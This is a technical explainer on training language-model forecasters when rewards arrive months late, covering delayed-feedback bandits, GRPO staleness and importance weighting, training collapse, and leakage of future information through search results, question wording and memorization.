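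Here is a constructed version for research. A lab can back either fast techniques or accurate ones, and wants library maintainers to make its techniques the default within a year. The signal is whether any library adds the technique as an option in the first week. If one does, the technique has a 60% chance of becoming a default, and otherwise it has a 5% chance. The chance of success is the sum over signals,

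$$\text{chance of success} = \sum_s p_t(s)\,\theta_s$$

where *p*ₜ(*s*) is the current probability of signal *s* and θₛ is the chance of success after that signal.

| | Added in the first week | Chance of becoming a default |
|---|---|---|
| Fast techniques, before the change | 50% | 32.5% |
| Fast techniques, after the change | 10% | 10.5% |
| Accurate techniques, throughout | 30% | 21.5% |

When maintainers lose interest in speed, the lab can see within weeks that libraries are adding fewer fast techniques, and can switch to accurate ones. If it waited for the final outcomes, it would keep backing fast ones for a year.

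Vernade and colleagues' algorithm uses a recent window of data to estimate the probability of each signal. It separately uses all the delayed rewards received so far to estimate the average reward that follows each signal. It then picks the option with the highest plausible value, given the uncertainty in both estimates.

Their regret bound is the sum of the regret from relearning the signal probabilities after each change, the ordinary regret from learning what the signals mean, and about one delay for each possible signal. With five signals, the delay term is about five delays in total, however often the world changes. A learner without signals incurs one delay per stable period, so signals reduce the delay term only if there are more than about five such periods.

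In simulations of 8,000 rounds with four options, three signals and three abrupt changes, the algorithm did better than standard methods that ignore the signals. The delays tested were 100, 500 and 1,000 rounds. At long delays, the regret of a method that ignored the signals grew in proportion to time even when it had the exact time of each change, because the timing was not much help without data on the new conditions.

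This approach depends on the link between signal and reward staying fixed. If new coding tools made it very easy to add a technique to a library, first-week additions would become common and would no longer be evidence that maintainers thought the technique was good. The lab would keep using its 60% figure, and the outcomes that could correct it would be a year away.

Vernade and colleagues simulated an unreliable signal by making the reward independent of it in some rounds. In a changing world, their algorithm still beat the alternatives when this happened in 10% or 30% of rounds, but at 50% none of the methods worked. In a stable world without delay, a 30% failure rate could make their algorithm favour the wrong option, while a standard method that didn't use signals found the right one.

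### How much can a signal save?

Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, worked out when signals help in the worst case. They considered fixed and changing versions of both links, from options to signals and from signals to rewards. Only the link from signals to rewards turned out to matter. With *S* possible signals, and ignoring logarithmic factors, regret grows as follows:

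| Link from signal to reward | Growth of regret |
|---|---|
| Can change arbitrarily | √((*K* + *d*)*T*) |
| Fixed, with random noise | √((*K* + min(*S*, *d*))*T*) |

If the link between signals and outcomes can change arbitrarily, the rate is the same as without signals. If the link is fixed, signals help as long as there are fewer distinct signals than rounds of delay. The algorithm waits for real outcomes until it has seen at least *d* of them after a given signal. From then on, it uses the average of past outcomes as soon as that signal appears.

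With 10 options and a delay of 365 rounds, the leading term without signals is √((10 + 365)*T*) = √(375*T*). With 5 signals, it is √((10 + 5)*T*) = √(15*T*), which is one fifth as large.

That fivefold gain takes a very long time to appear. The learner first has to find out what the signals mean, at a one-off cost of about (*d* + 1)√*S*, or 818 here. Esposito and colleagues prove that a cost of this size is unavoidable in the worst case when the link from options to signals can change arbitrarily. With one decision a day, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the comparison is roughly:

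| Years | Without signals | With signals, including the one-off cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,170 | 1,052 | 1.1 times |
| 100 | 3,700 | 1,558 | 2.4 times |
| 1,000 | 11,699 | 3,158 | 3.7 times |
| 10,000 | 36,997 | 8,218 | 4.5 times |

These are worst-case rates, so an actual learner could benefit much sooner. In Esposito and colleagues' simulations, which had 10,000 rounds, three signals and delays of 50 to 200, using the signals substantially reduced regret. The advantage shrank as they added signals.

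Signals can also be partly informative. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) gives a bound on regret under delay that halves, apart from a small rounding error, with each bit of information that early feedback provides about an option's long-term reward. The extra regret from delay ranges from its full amount when early feedback is uninformative to zero when it is perfect.

### What doesn't hold for a model forecasting research

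The result that delay adds only a fixed penalty assumes that outcomes are independent, which is rarely true of long-running questions about the same field. *Linear Bandits with Non-i.i.d. Noise* studies a related problem where the noise in successive observations is correlated, and finds that a simple adaptation of the standard results on delay is not enough.

Joulani and colleagues also assume, in the stochastic case, that the length of a delay is unrelated to the outcome. The question about method M breaks this assumption because it can resolve yes early but can resolve no only at the deadline. If 1,000 such questions were asked on the same day and 200 would eventually resolve yes, half of them within six months, the trainers would have 100 answers after six months, all of them yes. A model trained on those answers would learn to predict that every technique succeeds.

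This is the harder of two cases in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (2021), which warns that feedback can give a biased impression when delays depend on rewards. The trainers can avoid the bias by waiting until each question's deadline before using its answer, but then they lose the benefit of the early answers.

The results on signals help only when the number of possible signals is small, which is rare in research. Ten yes/no facts about a new technique, such as whether anyone has replicated it or released code, have 1,024 possible combinations. At one decision a day, a one-year delay spans only 365 decisions. Because there are more combinations than that, Esposito and colleagues' bound would not guarantee any improvement.

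The numbers in the tables are a poor guide to how many outcomes a language model would need, because a model has advantages that the theory leaves out. The bandit algorithms treat each combination as unrelated to the others and start with no knowledge of any of them. A language model can predict that a technique with nine encouraging signs will do about as well as one with ten, and its training has already covered many earlier techniques before the forecasting training begins. It also gets full information from each resolved forecast.

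But a language model's prior knowledge doesn't keep its rewards up to date. If the reasons techniques catch on change every year, and nothing observable in the first few weeks has a stable relationship to success, the model's year-old rewards will be as out of date as a bandit algorithm's.

The model may also have changed by the time an answer arrives. In Joulani and colleagues' proof, the options stay the same, so an answer stored in their queue for a year is as useful as a new one.

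## What if the model has changed before the reward arrives?

A lab that trains its forecaster every day is unlikely to stop for a year while the question about method M resolves. By then, the model may search, reason and assign probabilities differently from the version that made the forecast. The old rollout's score is still correct, but GRPO can't use it in the ordinary way. Policy gradient methods improve a model by sampling its current behavior and reinforcing the better samples, and the year-old rollout came from an earlier version.

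*Staleness* is the number of training updates between the model version that produced a rollout and the version now training on it. Most of the evidence about it comes from mathematics, where answers are available immediately and staleness arises instead because some rollouts take far longer to generate than others. Waiting for the slowest ones leaves expensive chips idle. *Asynchronous* systems avoid this by generating rollouts on some machines while others update the model, so the rollouts are a few updates old by the time the model trains on them.

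### Reweighting an old rollout

The standard correction is *importance weighting*. An old rollout counts for more if the current model is more likely to produce it than the old model was, and for less if it is less likely:

$$w = \frac{\text{probability of the rollout under the current model}}{\text{probability under the model that wrote it}}$$

Suppose that on the day of the forecast, half of the model's rollouts on method M ended at 0.20 and half at 0.60. The model then trained on other questions, and now only one rollout in ten would end at 0.60. The weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for a forecast of 0.20 and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for a forecast of 0.60. If M doesn't catch on, the rewards are −0.04 and −0.36, and the weighted average over the stored rollouts is

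$$0.5 \times 1.8 \times (-0.04) + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times (-0.36) = -0.072$$

This is the average reward that the current model would have earned. The unweighted average is −0.20, which describes the old model.

Reweighting old rollouts can't add behavior that the old model never produced. If the model has since learned to read the maintainers' public discussions, the old rollouts contain no evidence about whether that improves its forecasts.

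The trainers also have to save each token's probability when the model writes it. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) warns that recomputing the probabilities later may not recover the original values, because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can assign different probabilities to the same token. Saving a thousand extra numbers per rollout takes little storage, but a lab has to plan for it a year before it needs them.

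### Why the weights become extreme

A rollout's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its weight is the product of each token's ratio of new to old probability. Rollouts from Turtel and colleagues' Brier-trained model averaged 1,089 tokens. The weight of a rollout that long would be about 51,000 (1.01¹⁰⁸⁹) if every token became 1% more likely, and about 1/57,000 if every token became 1% less likely.

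Real changes go in both directions and partly cancel, but the weights still spread out quickly. Suppose each token's log-probability has shifted by an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. Then *n* stored rollouts of *T* tokens are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,e^{-T\sigma^2}$$

fresh ones. For 1,000 stored rollouts of 1,089 tokens this gives:

| Typical change per token | Equivalent number of fresh rollouts |
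|---|---|
| 2% | 647 |
| 5% | 66 |
| 10% | 1 at most |

In the last row, one or two rollouts with very large weights determine the whole update. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes the same problem in long agent tasks, where the weights can span several orders of magnitude.

GRPO avoids these products by giving each token its own ratio, which usually stays close to 1. But this correction ignores everything before the token. If a rollout on M opened with a line of reasoning that the current model would never start, GRPO still trains on the later sentences as though the current model might plausibly reach them. As *Baselines and Score Centering* explains, the theory behind token ratios then guarantees only that the updated model is better than the one that wrote the rollouts, which after a year's wait would be last year's model.

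*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes a compromise that multiplies only the ratios up to and including the current token. This keeps the correction for earlier text and removes some of the noise. It would help least at the end of a rollout, where a forecaster gives its probability, because the product there covers nearly every token.

### What clipping discards

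Single-token ratios can also drift a long way from 1, which is why trainers use limits like the 20% one described earlier. With ρ for a token's ratio and *A* for the rollout's advantage, the quantity that GRPO tries to increase is

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big)$$

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) gives two reasons for doing this: it discourages the model from moving far from the old version, and it keeps samples with very large ratios from adding noise. The effect on a token depends on how its probability has changed and how the rollout scored:

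| | Token now over 20% more likely | Token now over 20% less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout scored above average | No update | Update makes it more likely |
| Rollout scored below average | Update makes it less likely | No update |

Once a token's probability has changed by more than 20%, a late reward can only push it back towards its old value. Suppose the model has become twice as likely to mention how often earlier techniques caught on. Under GRPO, a bad score for an old rollout that mentioned this will make the model less likely to do so, but a good score will have no effect on that tendency, even though the trainers waited a year for it.

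*BAPO* (2025) found that as rollouts become staler, GRPO's clipping discards more tokens, the model's outputs lose variety faster and training becomes less stable. Some of the discarded tokens are useful for learning. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026), widening the clipping range from 0.8–1.2 to 0–5 restored strong early learning from stale rollouts. Training later collapsed, which the paper attributes to tokens in poorly scored rollouts that already have low probability under the current model. The wider range lets updates keep lowering the probability of those tokens.

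### What stale rollouts do to training

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied staleness and the learning rate together. (The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model.) They trained two Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on 7,500 mathematics problems. A copy of the model wrote the rollouts, and the system refreshed that copy every *S* updates. With *S* = 32, a rollout could be up to 31 updates stale. Both models gave the same results, shown here as the number of updates before the reward suddenly collapsed:

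| Learning rate | *S* = 8 | *S* = 16 | *S* = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | No collapse | 160 | 160 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | No collapse | No collapse | 320 |

Doubling *S* halves the largest safe learning rate. But lowering the rate can just postpone the failure. At *S* = 32, cutting the rate to a tenth delayed the collapse from 32 updates to 320, and the reward could rise in the meantime as if training were working. Song and colleagues had to lower the rate to 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ for training to survive for about 1,400 updates.

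The table is so regular partly because Song and colleagues could record a collapse only when the system refreshed the copy. They ran most settings only once, although three runs of the 3-billion-parameter model at *S* = 32 agreed. They tested an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family only at *S* = 16, where it followed the same pattern but took twice as long to collapse at the two highest rates.

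Old data can make training collapse, not just slow it down, because updates keep correcting the model for an earlier copy's mistakes. Suppose the copy that writes the forecasts is overconfident. The first update makes the model more cautious, but the next few batches come from the same overconfident copy and push the model to be more cautious still. The model can become far too cautious before it trains on any rollouts that reflect its new behavior.

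In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this kind of overshooting. Successive updates point in almost unrelated directions in ordinary training, but they increasingly line up when rollouts are stale. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model collapsed at about update 220 with a staleness of 8, 150 with 16 and 130 with 32. But Song and colleagues found that the time to collapse did not depend on *S*, so it is unclear whether more staleness makes collapse happen sooner or only makes it more likely.

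GAC compares each update with the one before. If the two are moderately aligned, it shrinks the part they share, and if they are strongly aligned, it skips the update. These are average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks, with a staleness of 16 in the last two columns:

| Model | Fresh rollouts | Stale, plain GRPO | Stale, with GAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 24.9 | 21.4 | 24.9 |
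| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 38.9 | 32.9 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 54.4 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 53.8 | 48.0 | 53.7 |

GAC recovers nearly all of the loss, and training with it remained stable at a staleness of 32, where plain GRPO collapsed. But its warning signal isn't fully reliable. Song and colleagues saw runs near the edge of stability in which successive updates looked unrelated until shortly before training collapsed.

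In *Stale but Stable*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) changed the clipping instead. For the tenth of tokens whose probabilities have changed most, their method stops updates sooner if they would increase the change. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 30,700 mathematics problems, refreshing the copy after either every update or every eight updates. With the longer interval, plain GRPO collapsed after about 430 steps. The best combination of methods didn't collapse, and it scored 35.83% on a 2024 mathematics competition with the short interval and 34.79% with the long one.

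That combination included two other techniques, which scored 34.00% and 33.13% without the new clipping. The competition has 30 problems and the model made eight attempts at each, so the gain with the longer interval is about four successful attempts out of 240. The avoided collapse is better evidence for the method than the gain in accuracy.

Many systems discard old rollouts. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026), Yoo, Park and colleagues delete stored rollouts above a maximum age. The rollouts reused in *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) were between one and seven steps old. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), Li, Ling and colleagues distinguish staleness that builds up while the model writes a rollout from staleness that builds up while the finished rollout waits. They matched the performance of ordinary training with 47.1% less computing time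 by rejecting surplus rollouts, mainly those that had waited longest.

An AI forecaster produces a rollout in minutes, but the reward arrives months later, so nearly all of the rollout's staleness comes from the wait. Discarding old rollouts doesn't help with twelve-month questions, because every rollout with a reward is at least a year old.

### FutureWorld's one-day delay

FutureWorld, the live system described earlier, has to wait for real outcomes. Each evening it stores the model's rollouts with the outcome and reward left blank, and the next evening it fills in the blanks and replays the rollouts through GRPO. To choose each day's 500 questions, software collects about 2,000 from 72 websites, a language model removes unsuitable ones, and the system picks a balanced mix of subjects from the rest. The reward is the negative Brier score, or −1 if the model fails to give a valid probability.

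The model makes each day's forecasts at 20:00, half an hour before it trains on the previous day's, so every rollout is one round of training out of date when its reward arrives. About 320 of the 500 questions remain after the system discards the unanswered ones. Han and colleagues used mini-batches of 32. If that means 32 questions, each round has about ten updates, and the rollouts are ten to twenty updates old when the model trains on them, similar to the staleness in the mathematics experiments.

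The accuracy and calibration gains mentioned earlier come from testing each day's version of the 3-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter models on the same 500 new questions. The trained models also improved on a separate five-day test with multiple-choice and numerical questions, and in some cases beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

None of the models appears to have collapsed, although the learning rate was 10 × 10⁻⁷. At that rate, Song and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model failed after 64 updates, and eight days of FutureWorld would be about 80 updates. Thresholds measured on mathematics problems evidently don't transfer directly to forecasting. One possible reason is that a Brier reward can take a range of values, while the mathematics rewards only marked answers right or wrong.

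Han and colleagues found that their models improved after training on day-old rollouts, which shows that such rollouts are usable. They didn't compare these models with ones trained on fresh rollouts, so we don't know how much the delay reduced the improvement. Some of the improvement may have come from the models learning to find other people's forecasts, since they could look up prediction markets.

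FutureWorld checks for each answer only once. A system for twelve-month questions would have to keep checking, because a missed answer would waste a year of waiting and because the questions that resolve on time may not be typical of the rest.

### From one day to six months

The experiments above cover staleness of up to about 32 updates. At ten updates a day, a six-month wait would be about 1,800 updates and a year about 3,650. Applying the results to such delays would mean extrapolating to staleness fifty to a hundred times greater, and from mathematics to forecasting, which none of these experiments supports. Under Song and colleagues' rule, the learning rate would be tiny at that staleness, but they fitted the rule to intervals between 8 and 32.

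One experiment suggests caution about training a changed model on old rollouts. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) repeated a complete training run on mathematics from the start, using the saved rollouts instead of generating new ones. Small numerical differences made the new model drift away from the original. Importance weighting didn't prevent this, and the new model eventually fell behind. Training the new model to imitate the saved rollouts kept it close to the original, but this works because the later rollouts came from a model that had already learned from its rewards. A forecaster still waiting for its first answers has no such rollouts to imitate.

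Staleness is measured in model updates, not days, so a lab could avoid it completely by leaving the model unchanged for six months. The rewards would then train the same model that produced the rollouts. But that model would have learned nothing else in the meantime, and by then the lab would probably want to use a newer one.

A model may be replaced before its forecasts resolve. The models in FutureWorld include one from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, released in September 2024, and a July 2025 revision of its successor, Qwen3, which first appeared that spring. A six-month forecast made by Qwen2.5 on the day of its release would have resolved in March 2025, shortly before Qwen3 came out. A twelve-month forecast would have resolved in September 2025, after both Qwen3's release and its July revision.

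Importance weighting is unlikely to work between two separately trained models, because their token probabilities would usually differ by far more than the 10% that reduced 1,000 rollouts to the equivalent of at most one. If the new model also splits text into tokens differently, the trainers can't calculate the token ratios.

The question, the evidence available at the time and the outcome are as useful to the new model as they were to the old one. Trainers can therefore discard the old reasoning and have the new model answer the stored question.

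### Learning from late outcomes without retraining the model

Another way to avoid staleness is to leave the language model fixed and learn only how to use its forecasts. *When Tomorrow Becomes Today* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with TimEvolve, a system for predicting series of numbers. Its language model reads news and reports and proposes different ways to combine and adjust the predictions of several numerical forecasting programs.

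Suppose the system predicts weekly downloads of a training library for the next twelve weeks and makes a new prediction every week, so twelve predictions are pending at any time. Before seeing any results, the system saves every program's forecast and every proposal from the language model, including those it didn't use. When a twelve-week period ends, it scores all of them against the actual downloads.

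The system uses the scores to update how much to trust each program, which kinds of proposal to prefer, and how far a proposal should change the programs' combined forecast. Each update applies to the latest version of these settings, which already includes what the system learned from other periods that ended during the wait.

The numerical programs don't change, so a twelve-week-old error is still evidence about the same program. Joulani and colleagues' queue needed this condition, which a language model in training doesn't meet because its weights keep changing. Hu and colleagues tested TimEvolve against fourteen other methods in eight subject areas. It had the lowest error in seven areas, and in all eight it beat a version of itself with fixed settings.

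A forecaster for method M could work the same way, by learning from late outcomes which of several fixed models or prompts to trust on questions about adoption. This would avoid the instability of training on old rollouts, but none of the fixed models would get better at reasoning about software libraries. Whenever the lab replaced one of them, it would also have to build a track record for the new model from scratch.

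## Can questions that have already resolved replace the wait?

Trainers can avoid the wait by using questions that have already resolved. They hide everything published after a chosen past date, have the current model forecast from what remains, and score the forecast immediately. This is the main practical answer to reward delay, and most of the training runs described so far used it.

In an invented example, a lab is training a model at the end of December 2026. The model's *knowledge cutoff* is the end of January 2025, which means its pretraining data contain nothing later. Method L, a forerunner of method M, came out on 1 March 2025. A year later, only two of the five libraries had made it their default, so the question about it resolved no. The lab shows its model the papers and release notes that were public on 1 March 2025 and asks for a probability. The reward arrives within minutes,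 and staleness is zero because the model in training wrote the rollout.

Training on resolved questions works because a forecast doesn't normally affect the outcome, so any model's forecast can be graded against the recorded answer, even if it was made after the question resolved. A research project that nobody ran can't be graded this way because it has no recorded result.

Labs can also store today's questions for future models to answer. But Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* that any fixed set of questions loses value as labs adopt models with later training cutoffs. For example, a twelve-month question asked in September 2024 would resolve in September 2025. Qwen3's weights date from April 2025, so its training data can't include the answer, but it may include up to seven months of news from after the forecast date. For Qwen3,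 the question could therefore have a horizon of only about five months.

### What the training runs achieved

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 on their 5,120 questions, which had forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. They tested it on 293 questions from Metaculus, a site where people post and answer forecasting questions, with forecast dates from February 2025 onwards.

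| Model | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| The same, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 |

The trained model beat a model seven times its size. Combining seven forecasts from the untrained model helped very little, so the gain didn't come just from averaging out random variation. But the untrained model was hardly better than a forecaster who always answers 50%, which left plenty of room for easy corrections.

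Yes/no questions give noisy rewards because bad reasoning often leads to the right answer by luck. Chandak and colleagues therefore trained mainly on questions whose answer is a name or a place, such as who will become Ukraine's prime minister. Their software turned about 248,000 news articles into 52,000 questions that resolved between January 2024 and April 2025, and they added 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus. For each question, they gave the model extracts from archived news published at least a month before the resolution date.

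The model gives an answer and a probability *q* that the answer is right. Under a version of the Brier score, it gets 1 − (1 − *q*)² if it is right and −*q*² if it is wrong, a difference of 2*q*. At 5% confidence, a right answer scores only 0.10 more than a wrong one. A model trained on this score answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. Adding one point for every correct answer reduced this to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on *q*, so the model's expected score for an answer is still highest when *q* equals its actual chance of being right.

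Chandak and colleagues call the resulting 8-billion-parameter model OpenForecaster. On 302 questions from May to August 2025, it had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which has about fifteen times as many parameters, although some larger models named the right answer more often.

The forecasting company Mantic describes a similar run in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, from March 2026. It trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen before a deadline. The questions were dated August 2024 to December 2025. Software researched each question once, before training, and stored the findings in the prompt. The model then described several scenarios for when the event might happen, and the system calculated the probability that it would happen before the deadline.

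Mantic used the Brier score as the reward because it found this more stable in training than the log score, though it gives no figures. It tested the model on a Metaculus tournament from the second quarter of 2025, using a scale on which always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. Without the prepared research and the tools for describing scenarios, the gain was about 3 points instead of 7.

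A fixed summary doesn't teach a model how to search. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides an environment where a model can do its own research on past events, with 1,568 events from Polymarket and 18.8 million dated news articles. The model visits at least three dates in each event's lifetime, and on each date it can search and read only articles from that day or earlier. Because the archive and the dates are fixed, trainers can put any later model through the same sequence.

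They tested twelve models on 230 events, using a Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, as in AlphaBet. Research tools improved the score of every model, but the best of them reached 0.546 and Polymarket's prices scored 0.498. (Traders may have had information that wasn't in the archive.)

Ye and colleagues also trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate a larger model's research in the environment. Its score improved from 0.924 to 0.749, where lower is better. Giving every option the same probability scores 0.771, so the untrained model did much worse than this baseline and the trained model did slightly better. Because the model was trained by imitation, the result shows that the environment produces usable training data but is little evidence of how well outcome rewards would work.

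### Search results from the future

All of these results depend on hiding later information from the forecaster, which is hard to do with an ordinary search engine. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for evidence on 393 resolved Metaculus questions, with Google's and DuckDuckGo's date filters set to the day each question opened. A language model then checked the pages for information from after that date.

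| Questions with at least one page that | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| gave strong evidence from after the date | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| directly revealed the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Some pages had changed since publication. For a 2021 question on whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the filter let through a missile database, first published in 2017, that listed launches through 2023. It also let through a 2016 article with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. A page can also reveal the answer by what it omits. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that runs to 2025 and mentions no war shows that there was none by 2024.

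GPT-OSS-120B had a Brier score of 0.108 with strongly leaking pages and 0.242 with clean pages. All 93 questions in this comparison had at least one page that revealed the answer, so the average effect across all questions would be smaller. Clean pages did no better than no pages (0.244), but Chandak and colleagues found that extracts retrieved from frozen archives improved accuracy by 9–18%, which suggests that search can help without leaks.

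Leaks do more damage in training than in testing. A page that leaks the answer inflates a test score, but in training GRPO also reinforces the searches that found the page. The model learns to search for published answers, which doesn't help on questions that haven't resolved yet.

A frozen archive prevents most of this because a stored copy can't contain anything written later. The articles still need correct dates. Forecast-Dojo uses the publication or modification date given on the page, or the date of the copy if the page gives neither. A page with a wrong date could therefore be included, although Ye and colleagues also screen for revealed outcomes. Levy gave models a tool that opens Wikipedia articles as they stood on a past date, and found it slower and more expensive to train with.

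The ranking of search results can also leak later information. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020 and got an article about the Electoral College. The connection between that date and the Electoral College became important only with the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. They suggest ranking by simple word matching or with an older model, though the results may be much worse. OpenForecaster's search tool ranked articles from 2024 with a model from the Qwen3 family, so it may have some of this bias.

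### Questions that contain their own answers

Trainers who write questions after the event know what happened, and their questions can reveal the answer. Over 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues' software selected contained the answer word for word, even though its instructions forbade this. A second model rewrote or rejected about 90% of these, and a text search removed the rest.

Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for hints. Once the leaks were removed, training on 30,000 questions made it better. Training on 10,000 questions with every filter applied improved it even more.

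News articles also cover things that happened more than things that didn't. Paleka and colleagues found that simple classifiers could answer over 80% of the yes/no questions in one news-based dataset by exploiting such patterns. One question asked whether police would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Only someone who already knew about the body would have thought to ask this, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes.

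Selecting resolved questions can also give away the answer. Suppose that in December 2026 the lab adds a question from June 2026 on whether a technique will become a default within twelve months. The deadline is June 2027, so the question can have resolved already only if the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10% in another, had answers that followed from the date in this way. Trainers can avoid this by keeping a question only if they could have confirmed every possible answer by now.

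### Answers the model already knows

Turtel and colleagues state that all of their training questions resolved after Qwen3's knowledge cutoff, but Qwen3 has no official cutoff. When Chandak and colleagues asked the models for their cutoff, the answers were usually October 2023 or June 2024, and the models generally treated 2024 as the future. These results suggest an early cutoff but don't prove it, and the weights weren't final until April 2025, two months after the first test questions in *Future-as-Label*. Any memorized answers could also have helped the untrained Qwen3 models, which had the same pretraining, so comparing them with the trained model is still informative unless training taught it to recall more.

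Official cutoffs aren't entirely reliable either. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o, but when Paleka and colleagues prompted the model with a cutoff of November 2023, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. This could have been a guess, since the press had already discussed a November meeting. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date instead, since its weights can't contain information from after that date.

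A vague memory of an outcome is enough to distort the score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat the leaked forecast as a mixture of the honest forecast *h* and the outcome *y*, with weight *w* on the outcome. The Brier score is then

$$\big((1-w)h + wy - y\big)^2 = (1-w)^2\,(h-y)^2$$

If a model would forecast 0.4 without remembering the outcome, and the event happened, its Brier score would be 0.36, where lower is better. If memory moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 0.7, the score falls to 0.09. That reduction is three quarters of what the model would gain by knowing the answer. The gain from memory is largest on surprising outcomes, where a forecaster has the most to learn from mistakes made without it.

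A model can score better on questions from before its cutoff than on later ones without having memorized any answers. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, and four still did better on the earlier ones, because a model's training data is more informative about events shortly after its cutoff than about events a year later. More useful signs of memorization are a sudden drop in accuracy exactly at the cutoff, or a different pattern from a similar model that can't have seen the answers. With these methods, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage at the tested dates in five models that a simple before-and-after comparison would have flagged.

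### Training on what happened next

Even a model that knows nothing past its cutoff date can learn about later events from its training questions. Mantic's test questions come from April to June 2025, but its training questions run to December 2025. For example, a September training question about whether a new minister will resign reveals who got the job, and an April test question might ask whether that person would be appointed. The training questions also cover April to June, so some could ask about the same events as the test questions in different words.

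Although GRPO doesn't train the model to reproduce the question, rollouts repeat facts from the prompt, and the reward contains information about the outcome. Mantic says the test questions were unseen but reports no check for related questions, so outsiders can't tell how much this matters.

The effect of leakage seems modest. One yes/no outcome provides very little information, and the version trained without prepared research gained only about 3 points, although learning the outcomes should have helped it too. However, Turtel and colleagues found in their 2025 experiments that a model can begin to memorize answers when it sees questions repeatedly. Leakage is unlikely to explain the whole 7-point gain, but it could easily explain the narrow lead over Gemini 3 Pro.

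A strict split by date fixes the problem. In Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a published training recipe, every training event closed before 20 October 2025 and every test event first appeared on or after that day. The recipe drops 49 of its 869 events because they were open across the boundary. Training improved the Brier score of GLM-5.3 from 0.205 to 0.153 and that of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 from 0.200 to 0.171. However, the test set has only 256 questions, and Qwen3.8's score was back at 0.193 three quarters of the way through training. A test on seven years of sports results would be easier to trust. The recipe also relies on an unconfirmed report that Qwen3.8's own answers place its training cutoff in early 2025.

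Leakage can also occur within the training set, when the model learns from a late question and then answers an earlier one. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but Paleka and colleagues point out that it also shortens the effective forecast horizon. Once the model has trained on events up to November, a question about December is only a one-month forecast, whatever its official horizon. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between sorted and shuffled training, but the evidence for their questions stopped one month before resolution, so order may still matter for questions that last a year.

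### Why long questions run out

The knowledge cutoff limits how long the questions can be. A clean question must start after the cutoff and resolve before today, so

$$\text{months in which it can start} = \text{months since the cutoff} - \text{horizon in months}$$

For the lab with a cutoff at the end of January 2025, 23 months have passed by the end of December 2026.

| Forecast horizon | Months in which a question can start | Separate periods that fit |
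|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 22 | 23 |
| 3 months | 20 | 7 |
| 6 months | 17 | 3 |
| 12 months | 11 | 1 |
| 18 months | 5 | 1 |
| 24 months | 0 | 0 |

The lab can write any number of twelve-month questions, but they must all start within the same eleven months. They will all still be open in January 2026, when a single event could affect every one of them. As in the example of adventurous and cautious years, hundreds of such questions may provide only as much information as a handful of independent ones.

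The lab also couldn't test what it had trained. With a strict split by date, the training questions have to resolve before the test questions begin, so twelve-month questions need at least 24 months, and this lab has 23. If it counts more cautiously, from a release date six months after the cutoff, it has 17 months, and its twelve-month questions can start in only the first five.

This is harder with newer models because, as Paleka and colleagues note, the gap between cutoff and release has been shrinking. A model released today with a cutoff three months ago has no clean twelve-month questions, and its trainers would have to wait nine months for the first to resolve, by which time the lab may well have another model.

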